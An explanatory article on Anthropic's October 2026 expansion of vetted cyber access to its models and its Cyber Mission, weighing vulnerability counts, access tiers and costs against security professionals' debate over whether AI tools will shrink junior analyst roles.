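# The debate among security professionals over Anthropic's October 2026 cyber access expansion and defenders' jobs

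## What Anthropic announced in October 2026 and who gets access

Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, made two announcements about computer security in October 2026. On October 6 it gave more vetted security professionals access to its strongest models, with fewer restrictions than usual, through its Cyber Verification Program (CVP). On October 8 it launched the Cyber Mission, which supports the people who defend critical infrastructure and open-source software and includes free scans of open-source code for security flaws. Security professionals on Reddit and similar forums disagreed about what this means for their work. Some feared for junior jobs or disliked relying on a few large providers, while others were glad to see routine tasks go. Most thought human judgment would stay essential. A fair amount of the disagreement depends on who can get the tools, what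 they may do with them, and who pays, and these details are easy to get wrong.

### Defensive work and where beginners start

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that an attacker could use to do harm. Defenders try to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and they also watch for attackers who get in anyway. In larger organizations, a team called the security operations center (SOC) monitors systems for attacks and responds to them. Its software raises alerts all day, for example when someone logs in from an unusual country or a laptop starts encrypting files at three in the morning. Many alerts are false positives, which means the software flagged something harmless. Someone has to decide which alerts are real and how urgent they are. Security professionals call this triage, and they use the same word for sorting vulnerability reports.

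A red team is a group of people with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A penetration test is a more limited attack of this kind, with an agreed target and end date. Remediation is the work of writing a fix and installing it after a test or scan finds a real flaw. Installation is often the slow part, because a hospital or factory can't restart its machines whenever a patch arrives.

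Beginners usually start as tier-1 analysts, who review alerts first in a SOC and pass the suspicious ones to more experienced colleagues. Others run vulnerability scanners and remind system owners to install patches. Red teaming is rarely a first job because employers have to trust testers with live systems.

### Why public models block most security work

In its October 6 announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic says its generally available models block most cyber work because cyber skill is dual use, meaning that a model that can find a flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. Much of the blocking comes from cyber classifiers, which are automatic filters that stop or reroute requests that look like hacking.

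Such filtering is hard to do well. A defender may ask for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to break in, to convince a doubtful colleague that the flaw is real, and a criminal may ask for one in the same words. When Anthropic widened an earlier program in June 2026, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge, and conceded that no developer it knew of had yet built ones robust enough for a general release of its most capable cyber models. Vetted access is based on the idea that the identity of the person asking might show whether a request is legitimate when its wording doesn't.

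Anthropic says on its help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, that they need no special access to review code, patch known issues or triage security alerts, because the public models already do these things. This matters for the argument about jobs because an employer who wants a model to take a tier-1 analyst's first look at alerts can usually use an ordinary subscription. The October expansion widened access to harder and riskier work, such as checking whether an exploit runs, taking malware apart, or attacking a network with its owner's permission.

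### From Project Glasswing to one merged program

The October program joins two older ones. The better known is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

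Anthropic expected that others would soon have equally capable models, and it intended Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations.

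The other forerunner was the first version of the CVP, which Anthropic had promised in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement for professionals whose legitimate work the new filters would obstruct. It had a single level of access and covered the company's Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Cycode, a software-security company that joined, said that prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stayed blocked for everyone, while verified members could use the models for high-risk dual-use activities, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it.

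In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to its Claude Security product and announced that it would expand the CVP (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On October 6, it merged Glasswing and the CVP under the CVP's name. Every level of the merged program includes Mythos models. An individual open-source maintainer with a paid account can now apply, whereas in April just over fifty organizations could use these models.

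### The three access tiers

The merged program has three tiers (no relation to the "tier" in tier-1 analyst). The table condenses the conditions that Anthropic sets for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organizations and individuals, including security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Organizations only: penetration testing firms and in-house red teams | Organizations only: teams with authority to attack critical systems such as power grids |
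| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits | Red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| What stays blocked | Most offensive work | The most severe techniques and attacks on critical infrastructure | Activities that Anthropic bans in every tier |
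| Vetting | Check of identity or business; target of two days | Also proof of professional standing; target of two weeks, currently longer | In-depth review together with the US government; no target |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Same | Same |

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approved users can also expect some legitimate requests to be blocked while Anthropic adjusts its filters.

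The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported how Claude Opus 5.5 performed under different levels of access on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks. Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. On these tasks, then, an approved red team is limited by the model's skill rather than by the safeguards.

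The figure for Defense Access is easier to misread. Red Team Access allows all 50 tasks and Defense Access only four, so most of the tasks are presumably offensive ones that Anthropic wants blocked in that tier. The test doesn't measure how often the filters interrupt a malware analyst or incident responder on an ordinary working day.

Vetting gets stricter from tier to tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and also vouches for its own security. For Defense Access, organizations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the credentials programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic stops accepting static keys in this tier and asks for phishing-resistant authentication.

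Red Team Access has a longer list of requirements, including background checks, devices under the organization's control, and limits on outbound network traffic. An in-house red team must document its employer's security program, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm with neither must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A freelance tester who applies as an individual is limited to Defense Access.

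Very few applicants get Specialized Access. They have to show that they have permission to test systems such as flight software or interbank transfers, and they have to list what they can't do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Approval covers only a member's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs separate approval for each service. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not prompt the model directly.

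In return, members let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default people at the company may review what its automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance to get models without the filters, though outside the top tiers some filters remain. However, an organization that already has a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the CVP with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

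### The 129,000 vulnerabilities

To support the expansion, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that its own scanning of open-source code found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical severity. The data come from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Anthropic therefore calls the total a likely undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

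The 129,000 figure came from a survey of partners, so the partners presumably did the verifying themselves, each by its own standard. The factor of five extends the surveyed partners' results to everyone else, which assumes the two groups are alike. If Anthropic heard mostly from the heaviest users, the factor is too high.

The Reuters report gives no count of how many of the 129,000 the partners have fixed. A much smaller number in circulation, 217 fixes, covers only vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself found and reported. It comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who tracks those findings. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on November 9, he counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked "fixed". The list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The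 trade press treated these figures as a verdict on the whole project, as in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). But the 217 exclude whatever partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products, and nobody outside those companies seems to have a total for those repairs.

217 out of 37,966 is not a fair repair rate, because most of the list seems to consist of candidates that no human has checked yet, and maintainers can hardly fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. A fairer comparison uses only the roughly 6,000 findings that people at Anthropic had reviewed by October, and under 4 percent of those are marked "fixed." This agrees with what security experts told Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, which is that finding flaws at AI speed helps, but fixing them is the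 bottleneck.

VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic and found only two that attackers are known to have used. The Hacker News reported that those two flaws are in the publishing software Ghost and the file server Rejetto HFS. The low number could mean that most of the flaws matter little in practice, that defenders closed the important holes in time, or that attackers haven't got round to them yet.

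### The Cyber Mission

When it launched the Cyber Mission on October 8, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. The program begins in two areas where vulnerabilities are especially hard to fix: the machinery behind power, water and transport, and open-source software, the freely shared code on which most other software depends.

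For the machinery there is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. Its subject is operational technology, meaning the controllers, control software and industrial networks that run plants for decades. Installing a patch usually means a shutdown, which many operators can't afford, and so a flaw that everyone knows about may go unrepaired for years, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, points out. Anthropic contributes its frontier models, on-site engineers and research on threats. It works through firms that infrastructure operators already rely on, and eleven of them joined as founding partners:

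- the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC
- the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks
- the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation

Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn which strategies are practical, and it admits that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". It is still unclear how the partners will test fixes without disrupting a working utility. The company has more experience with public bodies. In June it began a similar program for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and by October it had supplied models and technical support to more than half of the states.

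Anthropic created OSS Scanner for open-source software because it had too few people to review what its models found. Over six months, the models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important projects, and staff reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Normally, a project's maintainers (the people who decide what goes into its code) receive a report only after someone at Anthropic has checked it. Some organizations didn't want to wait and asked for everything the model had found in their software, including unreviewed findings, according to Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026).

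To sign up for OSS Scanner, a project's core maintainers add it to the service by submitting a pull request, the ordinary way to propose a change to shared code. Anthropic then decides whether to accept the project. According to the service's information page, *OSS Scanner*, the company looks for established projects that are critical to infrastructure or to users' security. It considers how many people and other programs depend on the code, how exposed the code is to remote attack, and how old and how actively maintained it is. New projects and copies of existing ones usually don't qualify.

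Once a project is accepted, Anthropic's strongest models scan its code periodically, and the reports go to the maintainers without anyone at Anthropic checking them first. Each report contains an explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw is real) and suggested ways to patch it.

Maintainers therefore take over triage from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and it warns that the faster reports may contain inaccuracies. Constantin adds that the company caps its liability at $1,000.

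An early result suggests that the maintainers may have to review many reports they don't accept as vulnerabilities. By VulnCheck's count, the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports were not vulnerabilities. It therefore accepted at most 15, or 44 percent, whereas Anthropic claims a true-positive rate of 94.2 percent for its findings. The gap is wide, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because curl's maintainers may consider a flaw that Anthropic counts as real to be an ordinary bug with no bearing on security. The sample is also small, with 34 reports to a single project. Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching as well.

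### What is free, and for whom

People in the forum debate speak of "free AI tools", which describes OSS Scanner well but the CVP badly. Accepted open-source projects pay nothing for OSS Scanner, though it takes their maintainers' time.

Anthropic offers the CVP only to paying customers, through its paid plans, developer accounts with billing set up, and cloud providers. Approval changes which requests the filters let through, but customers still pay for use. Pro subscribers who pass the vetting need additional usage credits to use Mythos models. On the Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable models together can take up at most half of the weekly allowance, after which subscribers use credits or switch to another model.

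For Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in grants of usage credits, which are prepaid use of its models, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. A token is a short piece of text, often less than a word. At that rate, a scan that reads ten million tokens of code and writes one million tokens of analysis costs $375. In August the company added a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities. This money also takes the form of Claude credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cyber-response team.

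Constantin, citing Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic did not say who will pay for the computing in the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program or whether the program's partners get free access to the models.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, runs a comparable trusted-access program for cyber defenders. Johnson describes both companies as supplying their technology to businesses and governments "free of charge" for defensive work. That is true of Anthropic's grants and OSS Scanner, but a company that wants Claude to do work it would otherwise give to a junior analyst pays like any other customer.

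## What security professionals said in online forums

This account of the forum debate comes from an October 2026 report by Cybernews, an online outlet that covers computer security. The views it described, on junior jobs, large providers, routine work and human judgment, are compatible. A tier-1 analyst may be glad to lose the alert queue and still wonder who will hire next year's graduates. Agreement that human judgment is needed also doesn't settle how many people a team needs, because four people can provide it instead of ten. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what employers will do with the time they save, which forum posters can't know.

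Forum comments are good evidence of which arguments circulate in a profession, but poor evidence of how many people believe them. People choose whether to post, and someone who has just lost a job has more reason to write than someone who had an ordinary week. Nobody checks job titles, so a self-described SOC manager may be a student. Readers' votes tend to push sharp comments above careful ones, and journalists then pick from the top comments. Posting, voting and selection by journalists all favor strong opinions. Cybernews reported the majority view among forum comments, which may or may not be the majority view in the profession.

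### A count of 892 earlier Reddit posts

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger and more carefully chosen set of posts from a slightly earlier period. Their paper, *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analyzed what Reddit users wrote between December 2022 and September 2025 about using language models in security operations centers. They searched nine security forums, kept 76 relevant threads out of 1,310, and classified 892 posts by hand. All but 29 of the posts came from r/cybersecurity, which has more than a million members.

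Many posts praised or criticized a particular aspect of the tools:

| Aspect | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Posters liked how much faster the tools made them, but few trusted the tools to work alone. One self-described senior analyst said the average time to triage an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. Another, whose team had switched to a workflow run by a language model, complained of spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling actual incidents.

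People wrote about the future of the work in 276 posts. In 28 of them, they argued that if the tools replaced anyone, it would be tier-1 analysts. In 20 they named skilled work that would still need people, such as digital forensics and penetration testing, and in 18 they said someone would have to supervise the models. Six posts were about accountability, since somebody has to take the blame for a missed breach. Nath and colleagues conclude that practitioners "overwhelmingly" reject the idea of a fully autonomous SOC. "Overwhelmingly" is a strong word for counts this small, though they found few people who argued the opposite.

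The figure of 28 may also be too low. The researchers wanted threads about tools and excluded those about career paths and interview preparation, where a worried beginner would be most likely to post.

Individual posts are hard to evaluate, even when they describe something concrete. One poster wrote that their company had let go of all eight of its tier-1 analysts. If the story is true, AI was only part of the cause, because older scripted automation had already taken over nearly all of the work before an AI tool took over the remaining phishing reports. Outsiders cannot check the story because the researchers removed company names and paraphrased every post they quoted to protect the writers.

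Some posters in October 2026 worried about depending on a few providers. Nath and colleagues did not include this concern among the six aspects they tracked, and the closest matches are cost and the fear of leaking company data to an AI vendor. The worry may have grown once people had to pass a vetting process to use the strongest models. In the older threads, posters named ChatGPT most often, in 90 posts, and mentioned Claude in nine.

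The study's age matters most for the complaints about reliability. Its newest posts predate Claude Mythos Preview by about half a year, and some of the oldest are about the first version of ChatGPT. Opinions on the October program could become outdated just as quickly, because Anthropic promises to give approved users in every tier its new models as they come out.

### February 2026: Claude Code Security

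Security professionals had already argued about this twice in 2026. The first argument began on February 20, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a feature that scans a company's source code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Shares in security companies fell the same day. According to Bloomberg figures cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new AI security tool sends cybersecurity stocks tumbling*, CrowdStrike lost 8 percent, Cloudflare 8.1, Okta 9.2 and SailPoint 9.4. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the industry, fell 4.9 percent to its lowest level since November 2023.

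Discussion soon spread from share prices to jobs. *Will AI Replace SOC Analysts?*, from the security blog CyberDesserts (2026), described a new narrative that AI was replacing security professionals and that established vendors were obsolete. According to Venture in Security's *Anthropic won’t kill cyber, but it will kill some companies*, predictions that "cyber is dead" filled social media for weeks.

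The share prices were a poor guide to job security. Okta and SailPoint fell furthest of the four, but both sell systems that control who can log in to what, which a code scanner doesn't replace. The Decoder attributed the sell-off to a broader fear that customers would use AI to build their own software instead of buying it. It considered this implausible because even if a program is quick to write, somebody still has to maintain, update and support it.

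CyberDesserts addressed jobs more directly, arguing that language models couldn't yet be trusted to make security decisions on their own and that Anthropic had accepted this by designing the product to apply no patch until a person approves it. The product did require that approval, but this is a weak reason to think jobs are safe, since one person can approve the work that several used to do. Anthropic has also since loosened its own checks by sending out OSS Scanner's reports unreviewed, although maintainers still decide what to do with them.

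Venture in Security argued that AI would enlarge the security market. Many companies rely on attackers never finding their flaws, which stops working once attackers can search almost without limit. Companies would then have to repair the flaws they had been able to hide, and they would also have more systems to protect. The 129,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners reported by July fit the claim that hidden flaws will be found fairly well. The claim that companies will have to repair them is harder to confirm, because few of Anthropic's own findings have led to a recorded fix. A larger market could also consist mostly of software sales, which would do little for graduates looking for a first job.

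Hiring data is not yet much use for judging the February alarm. SiliconANGLE reports that in the six months through March, job postings in the G7 countries grew 65 percent from a year earlier for senior-titled roles and 5.9 percent for junior-titled roles, but most of that period came before the launch.

### Spring 2026: Claude Mythos

The second round started in March, when Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos. In a draft blog post that it had accidentally made public, the company warned of coming models that could exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

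Security shares fell again. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each lost more than 5 percent in a day, and the Global X fund's loss for the year passed 21 percent, according to Bloomberg figures in VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* (2026). Investors seemed to fear both that the model would automate security work and that it would help attackers. Automation threatens security workers' jobs, while more capable attackers give employers a reason to keep them.

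After Anthropic officially presented the model in April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, described an "industrywide panic". CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* accepted that the model would change how companies find and manage vulnerabilities, but called the larger claims overstated. Its writer had just spent a week talking to the heads of leading security companies, who had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

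Career advisers tried to reassure people. Duke University's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI and the Future of Cybersecurity Careers* (2026) told students that AI would change security jobs significantly without eliminating them. It predicted that vulnerability triage, exploit reproduction and log review would be automated, and that demand would grow for people who can direct AI systems and check their findings. The Career Compass, a newsletter for job seekers, recommended supply chain security as a growing specialty and pointed to new audit rules in California as a source of compliance work. These advisers have a reason to be optimistic, since their own work depends on there being careers to advise on. Automating log review would also make it harder for beginners to learn to recognize a bad finding, because many analysts learned to do so by reviewing logs.

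A more worrying sign came from an instructor in Ireland, who wrote in June of hearing that "level 1 SOC contracts are not being renewed" and asked how to prepare students for this. The post appeared in a thread that Carlton (2026) had started on a forum run by CompTIA, an organization that certifies IT workers. The claim is hearsay from one country, and it is ambiguous. The contracts could be those of individual analysts or of outside firms that supply a level 1 service, and in the second case a company might have moved the work elsewhere. Instructors do have some reason to notice when students stop finding jobs, though, and the claim is specific enough to check against Irish hiring records.

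Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had dropped on the news of Mythos, but in October both companies joined Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program as founding partners. After the launch of Glasswing, a poster on the forum of CFA UK, a British society of investment professionals, had argued that security platforms built around AI would be among the main beneficiaries. This is also one person's opinion, and the success of such platforms wouldn't protect the analysts whose work they automate.

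Duke listed triage first among the work that AI would take over, yet by October Anthropic itself was short of people to do it. Anthropic acknowledged that people who defend infrastructure and open-source software face "severe resource shortages", which models like Mythos have made worse. In the short run, then, Mythos created more security work than it removed, at least in these areas. Much of that work fell to volunteer maintainers and utilities with little money, neither of which is likely to hire many junior analysts.

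### The same worry among criminals

Criminals have been having a similar argument. In *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, Palmer (2026) reported in June on research by the security company Sophos into underground forums, marketplaces and messaging channels. Some users feared that sellers of AI hacking tools would take work from people who write malware by hand. One complained that the products would get worse because developers would leave the coding to AI.

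Discussion of AI seemed to increase sharply after the launch of Mythos Preview. Many users were cynical about the model and thought corporate executives were overreacting, while others worried about what stronger models would mean for them. The researchers noted that the loudest supporters and opponents led the debate, and that some criminals may stay out of it while they test what the tools can do. The same is probably true of Reddit, since a team that has automated its alert queue has no particular reason to post about it.

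The study makes it less likely that the fear in the October threads is only a reaction to Anthropic's marketing or to layoffs at particular companies, since malware writers share it and are neither Anthropic's customers nor junior employees. It can't show that the fear is justified in either group. A loss of work would also be easier to notice among malware writers. Those who sell scripts would see prices fall, probably within weeks. Employers can stop hiring tier-1 analysts without dismissing anyone, and the applicants who lose out never learn that the jobs would have existed.

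## The view that AI tools will shrink junior security roles

People who fear for junior jobs usually have an argument in four steps:

1. Beginners mostly triage alerts, read logs, run routine scans and write first drafts of reports.
2. AI now does these tasks cheaply.
3. Employers will therefore hire fewer beginners.
4. Doing these tasks is also how experts learn, so hiring fewer beginners now means too few senior people later.

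The dull tasks that AI tools take over also serve as training, so people whose own jobs are safe have a reason to worry too. In *Efficiency Today, Vulnerability Tomorrow*, Cicero, the marketing chief of the security firm Security Risk Advisors, asks, if a SOC no longer needs tier-1 analysts, "what is our talent pipeline for a Tier 3 analyst?" Tier 3 is the most senior level of analyst.

### One alert, by hand and with AI

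The description of junior work is fairly accurate. ISC2 (2026), an association that certifies security professionals, says AI increasingly does or speeds up alert triage, log analysis, report writing, vulnerability ranking and basic threat hunting (looking for intruders who have set off no alarm). Many of these tasks, it says, have traditionally belonged to junior roles. The list doesn't cover all junior work, though. In *How do we train the next generation in cybersecurity?*, Pham, now security chief at a government insurer in the Australian state of Victoria, recalls starting out with vulnerabilities and access permissions. Managing permissions involves finding out what people need for their jobs, which is harder to hand over to AI than log analysis.

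*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of about 14 months during which two doctoral students worked regular shifts as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC. Most of their colleagues were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers used what they learned on shift to build an AI assistant called the Companion.

One alert they reproduce is about Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that makes a computer inside a private network reachable from outside. A student might use it to show friends a website running on a laptop, but an attacker might use it to send commands to an infected machine. The alert goes off when a device on campus contacts a web address made of four common words joined by hyphens, the service's default pattern. It includes two IP addresses, a time, the name of a hacking group that has used such addresses, and a request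 to confirm that the traffic is legitimate.

The table follows this alert through the SOC. Its last column is an inference from the researchers' account of the work.

| Step | By hand | With the Companion | What a beginner learns by doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the outside address | The analyst looks it up in several threat databases | AI does it | How much a good or bad reputation is worth |
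| Find the connection | The analyst searches the SOC's logs around the time of the alert | AI does it | How to search logs, and what normal traffic looks like |
| Identify the device | Internal addresses change hands, so the analyst looks up which device had this one | AI does it | How the network fits together |
| Identify the owner | The analyst searches the register of devices | AI does it | Who uses the network, and for what |
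| Reach a verdict | The analyst closes the ticket or escalates it | AI proposes, the analyst decides | When to stop looking |
| Write the report | The analyst writes it and adds screenshots | AI drafts it, the analyst edits | How to justify a conclusion |

Banstola and colleagues report that analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab, pasting them into the next and waiting, and only a small fraction of it making judgments. They therefore automated evidence gathering and left the decisions to people.

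Analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion, which labelled 40 of them uncertain. The analysts closed 26 of those 40 as harmless, including 15 Cloudflare Tunnel alerts. They knew that it isn't unusual for a university student to set up a tunnel, which they may have learned from the copying. The Companion had no tool for finding this out.

A beginner presumably learns this by repeatedly tracing suspicious tunnels to students' laptops. But someone who only read the Companion's drafts might learn it sooner, since a draft normally names the device's owner, and a colleague could simply mention it. Facts about a network are easy to pass on. It is less clear that beginners can develop the habit of asking what is normal there, before asking what is dangerous, without doing the tracing themselves.

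The people running the trial gave the Companion only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months, because a less experienced analyst might miss its mistakes. Analysts at this university therefore in effect had to spend months triaging by hand before they could use the tool that replaces that work. A SOC that stopped hiring people to triage by hand would have to find qualified users for the tool elsewhere.

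### Does cheap triage mean fewer hires?

For most of the trial, the Companion used GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model that anyone can download, on one Nvidia machine inside the SOC. Analysts still reused all or part of its text in 98 of the 108 closing reports, and the three heaviest users seem to have saved 30 to 50 percent of their time. The threat to tier-1 work therefore doesn't depend on models like Claude Mythos or on Anthropic's October expansion.

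However, the Companion's low running cost does not mean it was cheap to build. It fitted the SOC's work because two researchers had spent months doing that work themselves, and Banstola and colleagues leave open how easily it would transfer to another SOC. A company that buys a finished product may get less out of it. Even in this SOC, a person still closed every ticket.

Employers are tempted to cut junior security roles. According to INE's *The Hidden Cost of Cutting Junior Security Roles in the AI Era* (2026), security leaders keep hearing some version of "If AI can handle most alerts, why are we still hiring junior analysts?" INE sells security training and wants them to keep hiring, so it has no obvious motive to invent the question. MSP Channel's *Solving the leadership paradox to avoid a cybersecurity AI skills generation gap* reports that businesses are already cutting entry-level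 hiring because they believe AI will make junior roles redundant. That belief can lead to cuts whether or not the tools work.

People may also be blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a report from another training company, describes employers hiring senior people instead of developing juniors, but attributes this largely to new regulations that employers must comply with immediately. It calls the disruption of the junior pipeline "an emerging hypothesis". In Australia, employers already ask for experience when filling most entry-level security jobs, according to HCAMag's *Don’t kill your security talent pipeline in the age of AI*.

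A common reply is that security teams have automated their work for years and kept hiring beginners. OODA Loop's *AI Won’t Wipe-Out Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* makes a version of this argument, correctly noting that AI-driven automation in security operations isn't new. But the older tools at the university handled only single lookups. The analyst, whom Banstola and colleagues call "the integration layer", had to carry each result to the next system and work out what to ask there. The Companion takes over that work, so the fact that junior jobs survived earlier tools is only weak evidence that they will survive this one.

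A better reply is that faster triage may change the skills employers want without reducing the number of people they hire. Ajay Hayre, who recruits security staff for the British firm Robert Walters, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI has shifted recruitment toward roles that need AI expertise and hasn't necessarily reduced vacancies. A company that can investigate an alert in half the time may also start to investigate alerts it used to ignore. Neither possibility helps beginners much if the new vacancies require skills they don't have, and entry-level jobs could disappear even if the total number of security jobs holds steady.

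### Why one employer gains and the profession loses

A graduate hired as a tier-1 analyst costs a company more than her work is worth for the first year or two, once her senior colleagues' time is included. In return, the company used to get its alert queue cleared, which somebody had to do anyway, and she learned the job in the process. If AI clears the queue, training her costs as much as before and the company gets much less for it.

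The company also loses the skills it pays for when an analyst leaves. *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills that fade when an analyst changes jobs, such as knowing the features of one SOC's software, from skills that last, such as knowing how to approach an incident and which data to look at next. The lasting skills are more valuable, and a competitor can get them by hiring the analyst.

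Suppose, hypothetically, that training a beginner costs $50,000 and that a trained analyst is worth $80,000 more than her salary to whoever employs her. If half of all trained analysts leave for other companies, a company that trains one can expect $40,000 back, so it loses $10,000 on average and would do better to stop training. Yet all employers together gain $30,000 from each person trained. Each company does best by hiring analysts trained by other companies, but if they all do this, there will be no trained analysts to hire.

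James Lyne, the head of SANS, described the same outcome when the company presented its findings. "We all end up pointing at everyone else," he said, as quoted in SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). He added that if the industry signals that AI will replace the lower end of the profession, people may not bother to learn the basics, even if the signal is false. That alone could lead to a shortage of senior people.

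An article in Security Magazine describes entry-level roles as the industry's way of closing the gap between the skills it needs and the skills applicants have. It says that eliminating those roles leaves the gap in place and "just stops the repair". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues more harshly that if AI does all the basic scanning, ticket triage and log analysis, the industry "destroys the training-grounds" for its future experts and is left with people who can operate powerful agents but can't tell what has gone wrong when one fails. According to the blog Security Point Break (2026), these high-volume jobs give juniors corrective feedback, so when they guess wrong, they find out and guess better next time.

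As senior analysts become scarce, their pay rises, and at some point training a beginner is cheaper than outbidding a rival for an experienced analyst. Large employers with low turnover may never stop training beginners. But new training would be slow to relieve a shortage. Cicero thinks senior expertise takes thousands of hours of practical problem-solving, and HCAMag warns that a collapsed pipeline doesn't recover in a year or two.

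The prediction of a shortage also depends on a questionable assumption that its supporters rarely discuss, that AI will take over junior work but stay incapable of senior work for as long as it would have taken to train the missing seniors. Cicero says that senior experts can't be "synthesized artificially", but limits this to the time of writing. Anthropic already claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding vulnerabilities. If AI learns to do most senior work as well, the shortage may never come. The harm would then be lost careers for people seeking a first job, which companies would have little reason to pay to prevent.

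### Other ways to train beginners

Junior analysts could learn through work other than triage, which has been the usual training. The most popular proposal is to have them check AI's work. Cicero wants them to become "AI engineers" who prompt, audit and tune the systems that do the triage, working in pairs with tier-3 specialists. The British outlet teiss similarly recommends that juniors learn to interpret and validate AI output and understand how it fails.

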